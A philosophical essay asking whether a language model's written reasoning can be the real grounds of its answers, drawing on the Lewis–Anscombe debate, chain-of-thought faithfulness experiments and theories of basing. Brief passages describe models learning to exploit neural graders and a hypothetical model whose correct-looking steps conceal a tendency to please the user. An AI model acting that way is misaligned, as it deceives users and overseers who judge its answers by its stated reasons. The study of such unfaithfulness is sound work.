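# Can a language model's stated reasons be the grounds of its answer?

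## Two meanings of "because", and how a language model writes its reasons

The word "because" can join an effect to its cause or a conclusion to its ground. A cause is an event or condition that brings about an effect. In "the doll always falls on its feet because it has weights in them", the cause is the weights, which act each time the doll falls. A ground is a consideration that supports a conclusion. In "A equals C because both equal B", the ground is that A and C both equal B. This fact does not act on anything, and it would support the conclusion even if nobody ever thought of it or drew the conclusion.

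C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, gave both examples in 1948, in a note on his debate with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe about human thought. The same double meaning arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them write out reasons before an answer, and a reader naturally concludes that the model gave the answer because of those reasons. This may mean that the reasons support the answer, or that writing them caused the answer. Usually the reader wants it to mean more than either, that the model answered *for* those reasons, as a person persuaded by an argument does. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model's stated reasons (any reasons it writes for its answer, before or after giving it) can ever be its grounds in that fuller sense.

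### Four questions from a debate in 1948

According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), the debate took place at the Socratic Club in Oxford on 2 February 1948. It concerned a chapter of Lewis's book *Miracles* arguing that if natural causes fully explain human thinking, nobody has reason to trust any of it. Anscombe replied that Lewis had confused causes with grounds. Lewis accepted the distinction but thought it made the problem he had raised worse. A conclusion follows logically from its grounds, but somebody's *thinking* the conclusion is an event, and events are caused by earlier events. It then seems that people only ever think a conclusion because of what happened beforehand, and never because of its grounds. If so, the quality of the grounds would do nothing to make true conclusions more likely.

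Language models raise almost the same difficulty. Every event inside a model is an arithmetical operation, and it is not obvious where in a series of such operations the fact that a premise supports a conclusion could make a difference.

Anscombe (1981) reprinted her paper in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, together with Lewis's note and the minutes of the discussion. According to the minutes, Lewis took her to be separating logical reasons, having reasons (in a psychological sense), historical causes, and scientific causes (observed regularities). Each raises a different question about a model, as a simple case shows. Suppose someone asks a model when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. The model writes "95 minutes is 1 hour 35; 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40; plus 35 minutes is 16:15" and answers 16:15.

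The question about logical reasons is whether the answer follows from the text, and here it does. Anyone can check this by reading the steps, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

Anscombe asks whether the argument a human author put on the page really persuaded him, or whether he perhaps wrote it down "quite mechanically". A language model does everything mechanically in one sense of the word, so the fact that it is a machine does little by itself to settle whether the reasons it writes are its own. The main dispute is about what would settle that question.

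Whether the text led to the answer is a question about historical causes, meaning what happened on one occasion. Would the model still have answered 16:15 if it had written no steps, or had written 15:30 instead of 15:40? Researchers can often find out by changing the text and running the model again.

An investigator looking for scientific causes would try to find the regularities or mechanisms that produced both the text and the answer. They would describe how the developers trained the model and what computations it performs, and a complete description might never mention trains.

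At the debate, Anscombe complained that Lewis was still failing to distinguish "having reasons" from "having reasoned" in the causal sense. The same mistake is easy to make about models. If an experiment shows that the three steps led to 16:15, that answers the historical question, but it takes further argument to conclude that the steps were the model's reasons.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the example "To be or not to", after which a model might rate "be" the most probable. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the sequence. It then runs the model on the longer sequence, repeating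 the process until the reply is complete.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which determine how the model responds to any text and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, and a stack of layers then revises the list based on the context. The layers do this mainly through attention, an operation that mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's numbers, taking more from the tokens that matter more. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class".

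Training sets the weights, and it begins with prediction. The model predicts the next token in a passage from its training data, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, describe a toy model trained only on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "sleep" it writes "furiously". If its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, the weights gradually change until the model writes "peacefully" instead.

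After this first stage, the model can continue a text plausibly but converses poorly. Developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on human rankings of its replies, which push it towards the kind of reply people prefer. In one more stage, they train the most advanced models to write reasoning before answering. Researchers usually call this text a chain of thought. "Written reasoning" is a plainer name that leaves open whether the text records any thinking.

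The company DeepSeek described one version of this last stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, received two rewards of equal weight. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against prepared tests. The second was for placing its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network grade the answers or the individual steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such graders. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote at greater length and its answers improved. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarises the stages DeepSeek added for the released model, R1: an initial round of training on examples of written reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a final round to suit human preferences.

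So R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on whether any step was true, or on whether the answer followed from the steps. A paragraph of nonsense between the right markers, followed by 16:15, would earn as much as the correct working. Training still favours steps that make a right answer more likely, because it strengthens whatever the model wrote when it was right, and the model is right more often when it writes those steps. But the reward does not determine how closely those steps match the ones a reader would accept as good reasons.

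### Why it matters which comes first

Because the program feeds each new token back in, anything the model has written can influence what it writes next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this in a short formula. Let S₀ be the user's question, and let M be the model, treated as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

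where ⊕ means "with this token added at the end". The sequence is the only thing that passes from one round to the next. The activations add nothing to it, since the same text always yields the same activations; programs do store some of them, but only to save the work of computing them again.

Levy and colleagues compare a language model writing out its reasoning to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. Anything not on the board is lost, so it makes sense to write down intermediate results. An onlooker could still misread the board, because the person might do several calculations before writing a word, or use abbreviations that mean something different to anyone else.

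In the train example, when the model reaches the words "plus 35 minutes is", it has already written 15:40. Attention can draw on both that figure and the 35, so only one addition remains. When the model later states its answer, it can copy the 16:15 it has already written. Writing out the steps helps because one run through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Buckner note that written reasoning lets models solve problems with a long series of dependent steps, including some that no single run could solve. Chance also affects what the model writes. Before it writes "15:40", several continuations may have some probability. The program picks one, and everything afterwards proceeds from it.

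Now suppose the user reads 16:15 and asks the model how it got there. The model's reply is an after-the-fact explanation. In terms of the formula, if Sₙ is the sequence that ends with the answer, every token of the explanation comes after Sₙ, so the explanation cannot have affected the computation that produced the answer, though it may lead the model to correct itself later. The answer does influence the explanation, because it is now part of the text from which the model writes that explanation. The same is true of reasons that follow an answer within a single reply, as in "16:15, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 35".

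An after-the-fact explanation might still be true. People sometimes correctly explain in the afternoon a decision they made that morning. And reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily affect it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers and recorded their activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They then used a probe, a simple statistical test, to predict from these activations which answer the model would end up giving. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.988 for all five models when the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

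The difference matches how much the writing helped. On logical deduction, written reasoning raised the largest of the five models' accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent; on anachronisms, accuracy was 87.4 per cent without it and 87.8 per cent with it. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to the logic problems as they write, but have largely settled the answer to most of the other questions before they start. However, being able to predict an answer before the reasoning is written does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on it. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, at 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

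Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw written reasoning. When an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of its reasoning, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary may be accurate, but it was written after the model had produced the proof, so its wording could not have influenced the proof.

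### Four views

Philosophers have held, or provided the basis for, four views on whether stated reasons can be a model's grounds. On Anscombe's view, giving one's reasons is not giving a causal account, so even a complete causal history of an answer would not by itself show that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Lewis replied that assent is rational only when recognising a ground causes it. On that view, a model's stated reasons could be its grounds only if they helped, in the right way, to produce its answer. The by-product view holds that stated reasons are one more effect of training and that a model never answers for those reasons. One argument for this view is that such a system does not think at all, as *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (Stoljar and Zhang 2024) argues of ChatGPT. Another is that any thinking it does is mere association, as Gottlieb and colleagues suspect. The fourth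 view starts from Robert Brandom's account of language as a practice of giving and asking for reasons (Brandom 2018). On this view, to have reasons is to take on commitments for which others can hold one to account. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that language models add to the circulation of text without taking part in that practice.

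## Anscombe's view: causes do not displace reasons

Anscombe was answering an argument by Lewis (1947) against naturalism, the doctrine that nothing exists except nature, a single system in which every event happens because of other events. *Miracles* opens the argument with two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. One is that he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other is that the dog is black, and he has feared black dogs ever since one bit him in childhood. Both explain the belief, but only the first gives anyone else a reason to share it. Lewis attributed this difference to the belief's cause, which is rational in the first case (an argument from observed facts) and irrational in the second (an association of ideas).

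He drew a rule from such cases and used it as the first premise of an argument:

1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
4. Naturalists arrive at naturalism by thinking. So if it is true, their case for it is worthless.

Lewis thought that everyone applies the rule daily. If a heavy drinker with delirium tremens says the house is full of snakes, friends who know about his condition don't look for them. On the second premise, Lewis held that nature as a whole does not reason. He argued that if naturalism is true, the finest scientific argument has the same kind of cause as the delusions of an injured man with a bit of bone pushing into his brain. Naturalism would then be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs".

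He also considered the defence that natural selection may have eliminated people whose habits of thought were unreliable. He replied that people know about heredity and selection only by inference, so the defence assumes that inference is reliable in order to prove it.

Applied to a language model, the argument is that arithmetic on weights fixed by training fully explains every word the model writes, so none of its reasoning is valid. This version has no counterpart to the fourth step, because a person can call all of a model's reasoning worthless without undermining their own statement, as they would if they said it of all human thought. Defending the model by pointing to its training isn't circular either, because people can judge the results with their own reasoning. The conclusion about humans is absurd, which shows that some premise must be false, but the conclusion about the model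 could be true. Anyone who rejects it therefore has to find the fault in the premises, which is where Anscombe looked for it.

### Non-rational causes

Anscombe saw no sufficiently good reason to accept naturalism, and objected only to this way of refuting it. She began with the phrase "irrational causes", which normally brings to mind passion, self-interest, wishful thinking or stubborn loyalty to a party. Brain tumours and jaundice, she argued, don't belong on that list. They are conditions that people have found to accompany irrational beliefs regularly enough to be called their causes. Similarly, people dismiss the snakes that a drinker with delirium tremens reports because they already know that the condition causes hallucinations. Without that knowledge, the diagnosis would give them no reason to doubt that the snakes were there.

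Anscombe found the case of the man who fears black dogs unclear, and separated two versions of it. In the first, when asked how he knows that the dog is dangerous, he says that it is black and that a black dog once bit him. This is a ground, but a bad one. In the second, he gives no ground. He shakes his head, trembles and repeats that the dog is dangerous. His belief already looks groundless, and the story of the bite then confirms that he is expressing a fear. In both versions, the belief is poor because of what he can or cannot say for it, not merely because it has a cause.

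Anscombe argued that Lewis was using "irrational" for any cause that is not reasoning. Most such causes are only non-rational, such as the flow of blood to the brain, which is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The second premise is plausible if "irrational" is used in this sense, but then Lewis's examples do not support the first premise, because they all involve causes that people already know to produce bad beliefs. Lewis accepted the correction. The word appeared twelve times in the original chapter, and Smilde found that Lewis removed every instance when he rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition.

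The operations that led a model to write "16:15" as the train's arrival time are non-rational in the same way. An irrational influence would be, for example, a tendency to agree with whatever time the user hoped for. Finding only that the weights produced the answer does not show that such an influence was present.

### Validity without a history

Anscombe next asked what Lewis meant by "valid". She thought one would explain the word through examples, by pointing out why a bad argument's conclusion does not follow, or by setting out the form of a good argument and supplying any unstated premise it needs. People could still do all of this if naturalism turned out to be true. She could not see what further meaning of "really valid" Lewis was afraid of losing.

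Anscombe granted that if physiologists gave complete accounts of the scientist and of the injured man, neither account would contain the words "valid" and "true". This is because the physiologists would be treating what the two men say as events, not as evidence or argument. It does not follow that the scientist's conclusions are no better than the injured man's. To find out whether they are better, one reads the scientist's argument. People can discuss whether the reasoning in a piece of writing is good without knowing anything about how the writing came to exist.

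A reader can judge the model's working in the train example in the same way. The working has two unstated premises, that the train runs on time and that both stations are in the same time zone. The answer follows from the working if these premises are true, but not if the train crosses into another time zone. The fact that training produced the text is no objection to the answer of 16:15, and neither is the fact that developers may have rewarded the model for right answers without looking at its steps.

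Mathematicians can now judge whether a proof is valid almost entirely without considering its origin. In the programming language Lean, they can write a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program, called a kernel, to check whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel checks only the file, without information about who or what wrote it.

On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by one of their models that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has the rows a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables are longer but still differ only in their signs. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*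 that the determinant of an n-by-n table can be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications in n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) of these operations, for some positive constant c and large n. OpenAI's proof gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every power nᵏ, which equals exp(k log n), so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

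Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks certify them well beyond the standard of a mathematical journal. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic's model, Claude, found its proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. When the article appeared three days later, no mathematician had checked the whole proof by hand. People could know that the theorem followed before any of them had worked through the argument.

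The second case is the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself, which helps mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which here are infinite-dimensional spaces with lengths and angles. It asks whether every linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor must map some closed subspace, other than zero or the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal version of Claude had constructed.

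Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how to check such a result. The auditors rebuilt the Lean files from scratch and ran three separate kernels on them, all of which accepted the proof. They also unpacked the definitions in the formal theorem to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a wider class. This second check matters because a kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A person has to judge that by reading the statement, but again doesn't need to know how Claude came to write the proof.

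Neither check tests whether Claude reached the theorem through the reasons in the proof. The kernels would have accepted the same file if Claude had copied it, or if a program had assembled it by blind trial and error. It is also not obvious which document contains Claude's reasons, because Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation of the invariant subspace paper, and a Lean proof may differ in places from the accompanying prose version.

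An earlier batch of results shows how separate the two matters can be. In *The Mathocalypse*, written in October, Aaronson (2026) discussed 372 results that OpenAI had released the day before, some of them with Lean certificates, and reported that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One result proved a conjecture on which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, because it included irrelevant citations and appealed to earlier work without explaining why that work applied. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the proof was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. If a human had written such a paper, a reader might well wonder whether the author understood it. The certificate removes any doubt about the theorem, but not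 the doubt about whether the author understood the paper.

### What counts as a full explanation

Anscombe expected Lewis to change his argument. He might concede that natural causes do not make an argument invalid, but say that they prevent anyone from actually reasoning. On this view, to be rational, a man has to say something *because* he has reasoned. If natural causes completely explain his saying it, his reasoning seems to play no part in the explanation. On Lewis's behalf, Anscombe compared this to someone claiming to have killed a man by an act of will when a murderer had shot the victim through the heart. The claim fails because the bullet fully explains the death.

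Anscombe replied that Lewis was assuming a fact has only one explanation, so that once it is given, nobody can ask anything more. In practice, an explanation is complete or incomplete only as an explanation of a certain type. Suppose a man gives his reasons for being a naturalist, but they support only naturalism in general, not the physical variety he believes in. One could fairly call his explanation incomplete. It needs a further reason, which no facts about his brain would supply.

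Likewise, someone who asks why the answer is 16:15 may be told that the train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. If they also ask where the 95 minutes came from, showing them the timetable completes the explanation. An engineer who asks why the model printed "16:15" wants a description of weights and activations, and more detail about the computation completes that explanation. Each explanation can be complete without making the other less so.

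The shooting is different because the bullet and the act of will are rival answers to the question of what killed the man. A model's answer can have rival explanations too. Perhaps the model had memorised the timetable and took 16:15 from there, in which case the addition did not lead to the answer, even though it appears on the page. The rival explanations here are memory and addition. Pointing to arithmetical operations inside the model does not add a third, since the model would use such operations either way. Anyone who wants to show that the addition did not lead to the answer therefore has to find out what those operations were doing, not just that they occurred.

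### "Genuinely his reasons"

Anscombe held that if a man has good reasons for thinking something, and they are "genuinely his reasons", then his thought is rational, "whatever causal statements we make about him".

Anscombe's last clause claims only that when a man meets all the conditions, no further causal statement can make his thought irrational. Discoveries about causes can still matter, as her next sentence shows. A man may give good reasons, she wrote, and yet show so much passion or self-interest that people say he is not really speaking "for these reasons". His stated reasons are a façade in front of his real ones. Finding out what moved him can therefore show that the stated reasons were never genuinely his.

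Suppose the person asking about the train mentions that she has promised to arrive by 16:15, and the model writes the same three correct steps as before. Suppose also that it would have answered 16:15 even if the journey took 115 minutes, which would make the right answer 16:35. Its steps would then hide the real source of its answer, something like a tendency to please. They would still be valid, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake.

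Reasons can also fail to be someone's own because the person doesn't understand or mean them, as with Anscombe's author who writes an argument down mechanically. A schoolboy who copies a good proof from the blackboard without following it has no hidden motive, but he also has no reasons of his own. Adults seldom argue this way, but with a language model this worry is at least as serious as the façade, because some philosophers doubt that the model thinks at all.

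Showing that a model's steps are nearly always correct would not settle that worry. A Lean kernel checks proofs more dependably than any mathematician and accepts one only if every step follows, yet few people would say that the proof persuades it. So what makes reasons someone's own must be more than a reliable response to good arguments. Anscombe did not define what else is needed, and she could leave it out because her readers already knew how to tell a sincere argument from a pretext in ordinary life.

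Anscombe said this matters because if a man's opinions are not rational in this sense, people regard it as an accident when he is right, and they will not take information on his word. This is less true of machines. A station clock has no reasons for showing 16:15, but it is no accident when it is right, because somebody designed it to keep time. A model might be just as dependable about trains without having any reasons of its own, and someone who only wants to catch the train can rely on its record. Whose reasons they are becomes important when there is no record and people have only the stated reasons to judge the answer by.

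Anscombe ended with the principle that a causal explanation bears on a thought's validity only "as an indication", and only if people know that opinions with that sort of cause are "always or usually unreasonable". Delirium tremens is such a cause, but "processes in the brain" is not, since every opinion has those, including the good ones. "Training" is just as broad, because it lies behind everything a model writes. A critic of the answer 16:15 would need something narrower, such as evidence that this model usually makes mistakes when adding times that cross the hour. Even that would be only an indication, and anyone who did the sum could disregard it. Similarly, a mathematician who thinks that models usually write bad proofs can still accept one that a proof assistant's kernel has verified.

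### Asking a model to explain itself

What Anscombe said about validity requires only a text, so it applies to language models too. The rest of her reply depends on people being able to explain themselves. Suppose someone asks her why she half-turned towards the door. She says that she thought she saw a friend coming in, then realized it was someone else. This may be the right explanation even if she said nothing of the kind to herself at the time, and she does not arrive at it by observing two events and a causal relation between them. Reasons and motives, she wrote, are "what is elicited from someone whom we ask to explain himself". People who doubt the answer ask the speaker to consider the matter more searchingly, rather than asking whether the case fits a causal law. She concluded that discovering causal laws for all human behaviour would not show that a man's reasons were not his.

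Smilde sums up Anscombe's position as "rationality has no causes, and needs no causes", which is stronger than what Anscombe wrote. She allowed that one can ask what historically led a man to his opinion, and that it is natural to call this a question about causes. But she held that "cause" here does not mean an instance of an observed regularity, as it does in talk of scientific laws. The man answers by relating what he thought. If his questioner accepts that he had those thoughts and afterwards held the opinion, Anscombe considered it extraordinarily odd to ask what reason he has for saying that the one resulted from the other.

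It is not odd to ask whether a language model's answer resulted from the reasoning steps written before it. Cox and colleagues found that small models' answers were often largely settled before the models wrote any reasoning. People normally take for granted that thinking something through has some connection with what a person ends up believing. For a language model, that connection is what is in dispute, so describing the steps in order cannot resolve the question.

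It is also unclear what we get by asking a model to explain itself. The model's reply depends only on its weights, the text so far and chance. Suppose a user writes the three steps and "16:15" and inserts them into the conversation as the model's own output. The model then receives the same text as if it had written them, so it is exactly as likely to give any particular explanation. A person would usually be able to say that they had not written the steps.

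The explanation can still have value. The same text always yields the same activations, so a model explaining an answer it actually gave can draw on the activations that produced it. Experiments on models' self-reports must test whether they do this well. Anscombe could treat a person's explanation as the normal way to learn their reasons, and doubt as the exception. Nobody can assume the same about a model before such experiments. Asking it for a deeper explanation does not remove the difficulty, because it produces that explanation in the same way as the first.

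Everyone at the debate already accepted that people have reasons. Naturalism, as Lewis described it, seemed to rule this out, but Anscombe showed that a causal explanation does not. Her argument is enough to answer a critic who says that a model cannot have reasons because it only multiplies numbers. But it does not show that a model has reasons, because it took for granted that people do and only defended that assumption. Even for people, Anscombe came to think that she had underestimated the problem. In 1981 she still thought her criticisms of Lewis were just, but wrote that nobody had yet explained how the grounds of a belief are connected to someone's actually coming to hold it.

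## The reply that a reason must also be a cause

At the 1948 debate, Lewis already had an answer to the question that Anscombe still thought open in 1981. According to the minutes, he held that recognising a ground can cause a person to accept a conclusion, and that accepting it is rational only when this is the cause. He compared recognising a ground to perceiving. A person sees a tree only if the tree is among the causes of their experience, and he thought a person recognises a ground only if the ground is among the causes of the recognition. If he was right, then even if a model wrote good steps followed by the right answer, it answered 16:15 for the reasons it wrote only if those reasons helped produce the answer.

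### Why grounds would have to make a difference

Lewis's note on the debate contains a point about probability, which Bayes's rule makes exact. Consider a large number of possible answers to various questions. Let G mean that good grounds support an answer, and let B mean that a certain thinker accepts it. Then

P(G | B) = P(B | G) × P(G) / P(B).

If good grounds (G) make no difference to whether the thinker accepts an answer (B), then P(B | G) equals P(B), and so P(G | B) equals P(G). If one in ten possible answers has good grounds, then one in ten of the answers the thinker accepts will too, the same as if it chose at random. If the thinker instead accepts 90 per cent of the well-grounded answers and 10 per cent of the others, half of what it accepts will be well grounded. This matters only to people who have to rely on the thinker because they can't check the argument themselves.

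Lewis made this point the centre of his chapter when he rewrote it for the 1960 edition of *Miracles*. Reppert (2021), in *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis*, thinks Lewis accepted Anscombe's claim that his original argument failed, but not her claim that every attempt to refute naturalism by appealing to the validity of reasoning must fail.

In one of the new chapter's examples, someone concludes that Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet. His staying in bed is a ground for the belief, but the belief is also an event with causes, and Lewis asked how a lack of logical grounds could prevent it from occurring. He saw that one thought can't cause another simply by being a ground for it, because anyone who thought "This is glass" would then draw every conclusion that follows. He therefore suggested that a thought causes another "not by being, but by being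 seen to be, a ground for it".

He then argued that natural causes could never amount to this kind of seeing. A ringing in the ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it, and he thought a belief is not knowledge if something other than the known truth fully explains it. He also denied that habit could become insight. People who have often found fire where they saw smoke will expect fire the next time, just as people who had met only white swans expected the next one to be white. For Lewis, such an expectation becomes an inference only when someone reasons that things always found together are probably connected, and tries to discover the connection.

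Lewis's claim about nature is harder to defend than his claim that grounds must make a difference. A pocket calculator shows that natural causes can make an answer depend on whether there are grounds for it. Its circuits respond to voltages that stand for 40 and 35, not to the abstract fact that 40 and 35 make 75, and engineers have arranged them to produce the right total whichever numbers someone enters. Lewis could reply that the engineers saw the truth and the calculator did not. But then ordinary causes are enough to deal with the worry about probability, and he still has to explain what seeing the truth adds.

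Anscombe found the rewritten chapter "much less slick" than the original and closer to the real difficulty of the subject. She complained that Lewis had not explored its central idea, an act of knowing that depends solely on what the person knows, and that he still relied on the notion of a full explanation without examining it. She returned to the chapter in a 1985 talk, which Gregory Bassham summarises in *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017). She observed that a printing press determines every word in a book, yet nobody doubts the book's argument for that reason. One reader of the summary objected that the author had largely determined how the press was set up. The objection doesn't weaken Anscombe's point about the argument, but it helps Lewis, because a book is a dependable source only if somebody's knowledge of the subject affected what the press printed. Bassham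 reports that Anscombe, too, found it deeply puzzling how logical grounds could cause anyone to draw a conclusion.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson gave what became the standard argument that reasons for actions are causes, without drawing Lewis's conclusions about nature. Several philosophers, including Anscombe, held that giving a person's reason for an action is a different kind of explanation from giving its cause. Davidson agreed that a reason is special because it shows what the person saw in the action. If a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, his reason makes sense of his turning on the light but not of his alerting a prowler outside, although he did both with the same movement.

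But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Davidson discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turning. Suppose the driver knows that he ought to signal, and has also just seen a friend on the pavement. Either fact would make sense of his raising his arm. If he was only waving, he did not raise it because he had to signal, even though he had that reason. On Davidson's view, the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to raise his arm. Davidson presented this as the best available explanation of the word "because", and challenged those who rejected it to find a better one.

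He also answered the objection that causes involve regularities and reasons do not. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, but probably couldn't say in general which blows break which windows. Similarly, we can say that a reason caused an action without knowing any law that connects the two.

Neta's *Basing is Conjuring* applies Davidson's insight to beliefs. In Neta's example, So-Hyun's friend Adede points at a hairless dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede about dogs, although her evidence indicates that she should. But the remark makes her notice the dog and reminds her what the breed looks like, and she concludes from what she remembers that the dog is a Chinese Crested. Adede's remark is a good reason to believe this and part of the explanation of why So-Hyun believes it, but it is not a reason for which she believes it. Neta concludes that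 a reason for which someone believes something is always a reason why they believe it, but that even a good reason why someone believes something need not be a reason for which they believe it.

The case shows how experiments on models could mislead. If an experimenter replayed the scene without Adede's remark, So-Hyun would not form the belief, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that she had believed it on Adede's word.

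A follower of Anscombe could say that causation isn't needed to pick out So-Hyun's reason. If asked, she will say that she recognised the dog and that Adede knows nothing about breeds. This reply is reasonable for people but helps much less with a language model, because nobody can take its explanations on trust. Davidson's test at least gives researchers something to look for that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

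### Theories of the basing relation

The basing relation connects a belief to a reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that a person may have several good reasons for a belief, but only those the belief is based on help to justify the person in holding it. Theories of the relation are about beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. To apply these theories to a model, one can use "belief" to mean whatever internal state leads the model to give its answer.

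Most theories are causal. In the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused the belief or now sustains it. The second possibility matters because a person's reasons can change while the belief stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone considers Pablo Neruda a great poet on the grounds that he was a revolutionary and that every great poet is one. Later they notice that this doesn't follow, but they still believe he was great because they have since learned that he won the Nobel Prize in literature, which they think only great poets win. The basis of a model's answer might change in the same way. Suppose a model recalls 16:15 from a timetable and adds up the times only when the user asks for its reasons. The sum can't be why it first gave the answer, but it could be why it repeats the answer when the user expresses doubt.

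Keith Lehrer (1971) offered a counterexample to causal theories, the "gypsy lawyer", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence. He sees that the argument is correct, but it could never have convinced him without the cards, because he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found. Lehrer thought the argument gives the lawyer knowledge although it does not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed. It seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent if he believes it solely because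 of the cards.

Goldman's answer seems the better one if the question is for what reason the lawyer holds his belief. The example is persuasive partly because the lawyer understands the argument and so could defend his belief in court. We can't assume the same understanding in a model that takes 16:15 from memory and writes a correct sum beside it.

Marshall Swain tried to satisfy both sides with a counterfactual theory. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still had both the reason and the belief. If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, he could not have had the desire that kept the argument from affecting him, so the argument would have caused his belief. Swain's theory therefore counts the argument among his reasons.

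Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time of a complete swing. For small swings the formula is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where T is the period, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds. The student's belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But she also knows that she could work out the length from the period. According to Tolliver, if she had never measured the length but still had both beliefs, the belief about the period would have caused the belief about the length. Swain's theory would then make each belief a basis for the other. A defender of the theory might exclude this case by ruling out any new calculation, since the student would have to make one to get from the period to the length. The same confusion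 of direction could arise with a model that first recalls 16:15 and then chooses steps that lead to it.

According to doxastic theories, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. This accounts for the lawyer, who thinks that his argument is correct. However, a young child may believe things for reasons without having the idea of a good reason. The theory also wrongly implies that some beliefs rest on reasons. Ezekiel, a cult member, believes whatever his leader tells him. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but that does not make his belief that it is raining rest on his belief in God. If developers trained a model to say of any steps that they supported its answer, its saying so would be no better evidence that the answer rested on those steps than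 Ezekiel's saying so would be about his beliefs.

Keith Allen Korcz combines the two approaches. On his theory, either a suitable causal connection or a belief about support is enough, but the belief about support must come in a suitable way from the reason and the belief it concerns. This rules out Ezekiel, whose opinion came from his leader. It also means that even a theory designed to allow for the lawyer has to explain which causes are suitable.

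### Causes of the wrong kind

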